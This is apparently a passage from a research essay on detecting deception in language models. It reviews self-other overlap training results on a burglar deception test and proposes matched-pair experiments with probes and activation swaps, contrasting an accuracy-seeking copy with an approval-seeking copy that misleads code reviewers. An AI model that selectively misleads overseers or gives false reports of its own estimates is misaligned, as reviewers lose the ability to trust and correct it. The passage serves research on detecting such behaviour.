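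In the main test, both the model and a burglar called Bob want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which of two rooms contains it, and Bob asks the model which one. Carauleanu and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it recommended the room with a cheap object. They also tested whether the models could still tell Bob's beliefs apart from their own. In this second test, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is.

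| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after | Correct about Bob's belief before | Correct about Bob's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 100% | 95.2% |

This is a large change, given that asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. It is also what we would hope to see from a method that changes the selection rule but not the belief predictor. General performance fell slightly in the two larger models. Those two models also stopped deceiving in a treasure hunt they hadn't trained on, while Mistral still deceived in more than 99% of those cases.

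But there is a simpler explanation for the main result. If you want to steal the expensive object and have to recommend a room to yourself, you choose the room that contains it. Training a model to treat Bob's request like its own therefore teaches it to give the answer the test counts as honest. The model may have learned to answer this kind of question without learning much about honesty. Its success on the treasure hunt is some evidence against this, though the model also chooses between misleading Bob and helping him there.

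A model that treated its listener too much like itself would also be a poor tutor, because it might leave out the step that a student doesn't know. Asking the model where Bob thinks an object is wouldn't reveal this problem, since a model can answer such questions correctly and still fail to apply the answer, as GPT-4o did with Mary and the moldy chips. A better check would have the trained model find out what a student has misunderstood and choose an explanation.

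*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that safety training makes models less likely to claim to have minds, and that this tendency is separate from their theory-of-mind abilities, both in behavior and internally. This is further evidence that developers can change how a model represents itself without damaging its theory of mind. But it supports self-other overlap only indirectly, because claiming to be conscious differs from representing a listener's knowledge.

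In a separate experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues trained simple agents to move toward a goal, and rewarded some of them for luring another agent to a fake goal. The internal states of these deceptive agents overlapped less between when the other agent was nearby and when it wasn't. With enough trials, average overlap identified the deceptive agents every time. But the honest agents had no reason to consider the other agent, so low overlap could have meant only that an agent was responding to the other one, which a helpful guide would also have to do.

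### An experiment with matched pairs

To find out whether internals reveal the difference, researchers would need models that make the same predictions about the same listener and differ only in how they use those predictions. They could train two copies of one model to report on software patches, rewarding one for bringing the reviewer's belief closer to the truth and the other for making the reviewer more confident. Because the rewards define how each copy should choose its messages, the researchers wouldn't have to judge from a transcript whether a message was deceptive.

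The copies' predictions might diverge during training, since learning reviewers' weaknesses helps the approval-seeker more. The researchers should therefore measure what each copy predicts the reviewer will believe after each possible report, and keep only the cases where these estimates match. An approval-seeker might give false estimates when asked, so reading them with a probe would be better, as Zhu and colleagues did for the beliefs of characters in stories.

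The most informative test would use sound patches. Both copies would send the same full, truthful report, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing misleading content. If the probe still distinguished the copies, and its output predicted which one would mislead reviewers about faulty patches, it would be detecting a difference that isn't visible in their behavior on sound patches. The hidden-goal experiment came close to this test by comparing identical denials, but one of the models in it was lying.

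A probe might only detect an accidental difference between two training runs. To rule that out, the researchers would train many pairs and test each probe on pairs it hadn't seen. They would also need control pairs that differ in an irrelevant reward, such as one for shorter reports. Other pairs could cover tutoring, with one copy rewarded for teaching students the right answer and the other for leaving them with the wrong one. A probe trained only on patch reports should flag the misleading tutor but not the helpful one.

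Swapping activations, as Prakash and colleagues did, would test whether the probe had found the selection rule itself. Suppose both copies are reporting on a faulty patch, and both predict that the reviewer will be 10% confident in the patch after reading the full report and 85% confident after reading the selective one. The table shows what should happen if the researchers can change the predictions and the rule separately.

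| Change | Expected confidence after a full report | Accuracy-seeker sends | Approval-seeker sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Full report | Selective report |
| Exchange the predictions for the two reports | 85% | Selective report | Full report |
| Exchange the two copies' selection rules | 10% | Selective report | Full report |

The last two changes lead to the same reports, but only the first of them alters what the copies expect the reviewer to believe. If every attempt to change the rule also changed the predictions, the two probably wouldn't be neatly separable in the model, and an overseer would have trouble forbidding one without the other.

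The rewards also don't guarantee that either copy plans around the reviewer. An approval-seeker might just learn a habit of leaving out bad news. The researchers could check this by introducing a reviewer who takes any short, favorable report as a sign of a hidden fault. Only a model that was planning for approval would change its report for this reviewer. To see whether the final reports misled a reviewer, they could measure how far the reviewer's beliefs were from the truth, as Abdulhai and colleagues did in simulated conversations.

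To test the skeptics' argument, the researchers could also restate the same choice as finding a route through a network, with the reviewer's confidence as one of the numbers and no mention of people, reports or beliefs. A probe that worked on ordinary patch reports but failed here would have the same weakness as the blocking mechanism in the biology lab story. But if swapping the selection rules still changed which route each copy chose, the models would still differ internally, and the overseer would need a better way to read that difference.
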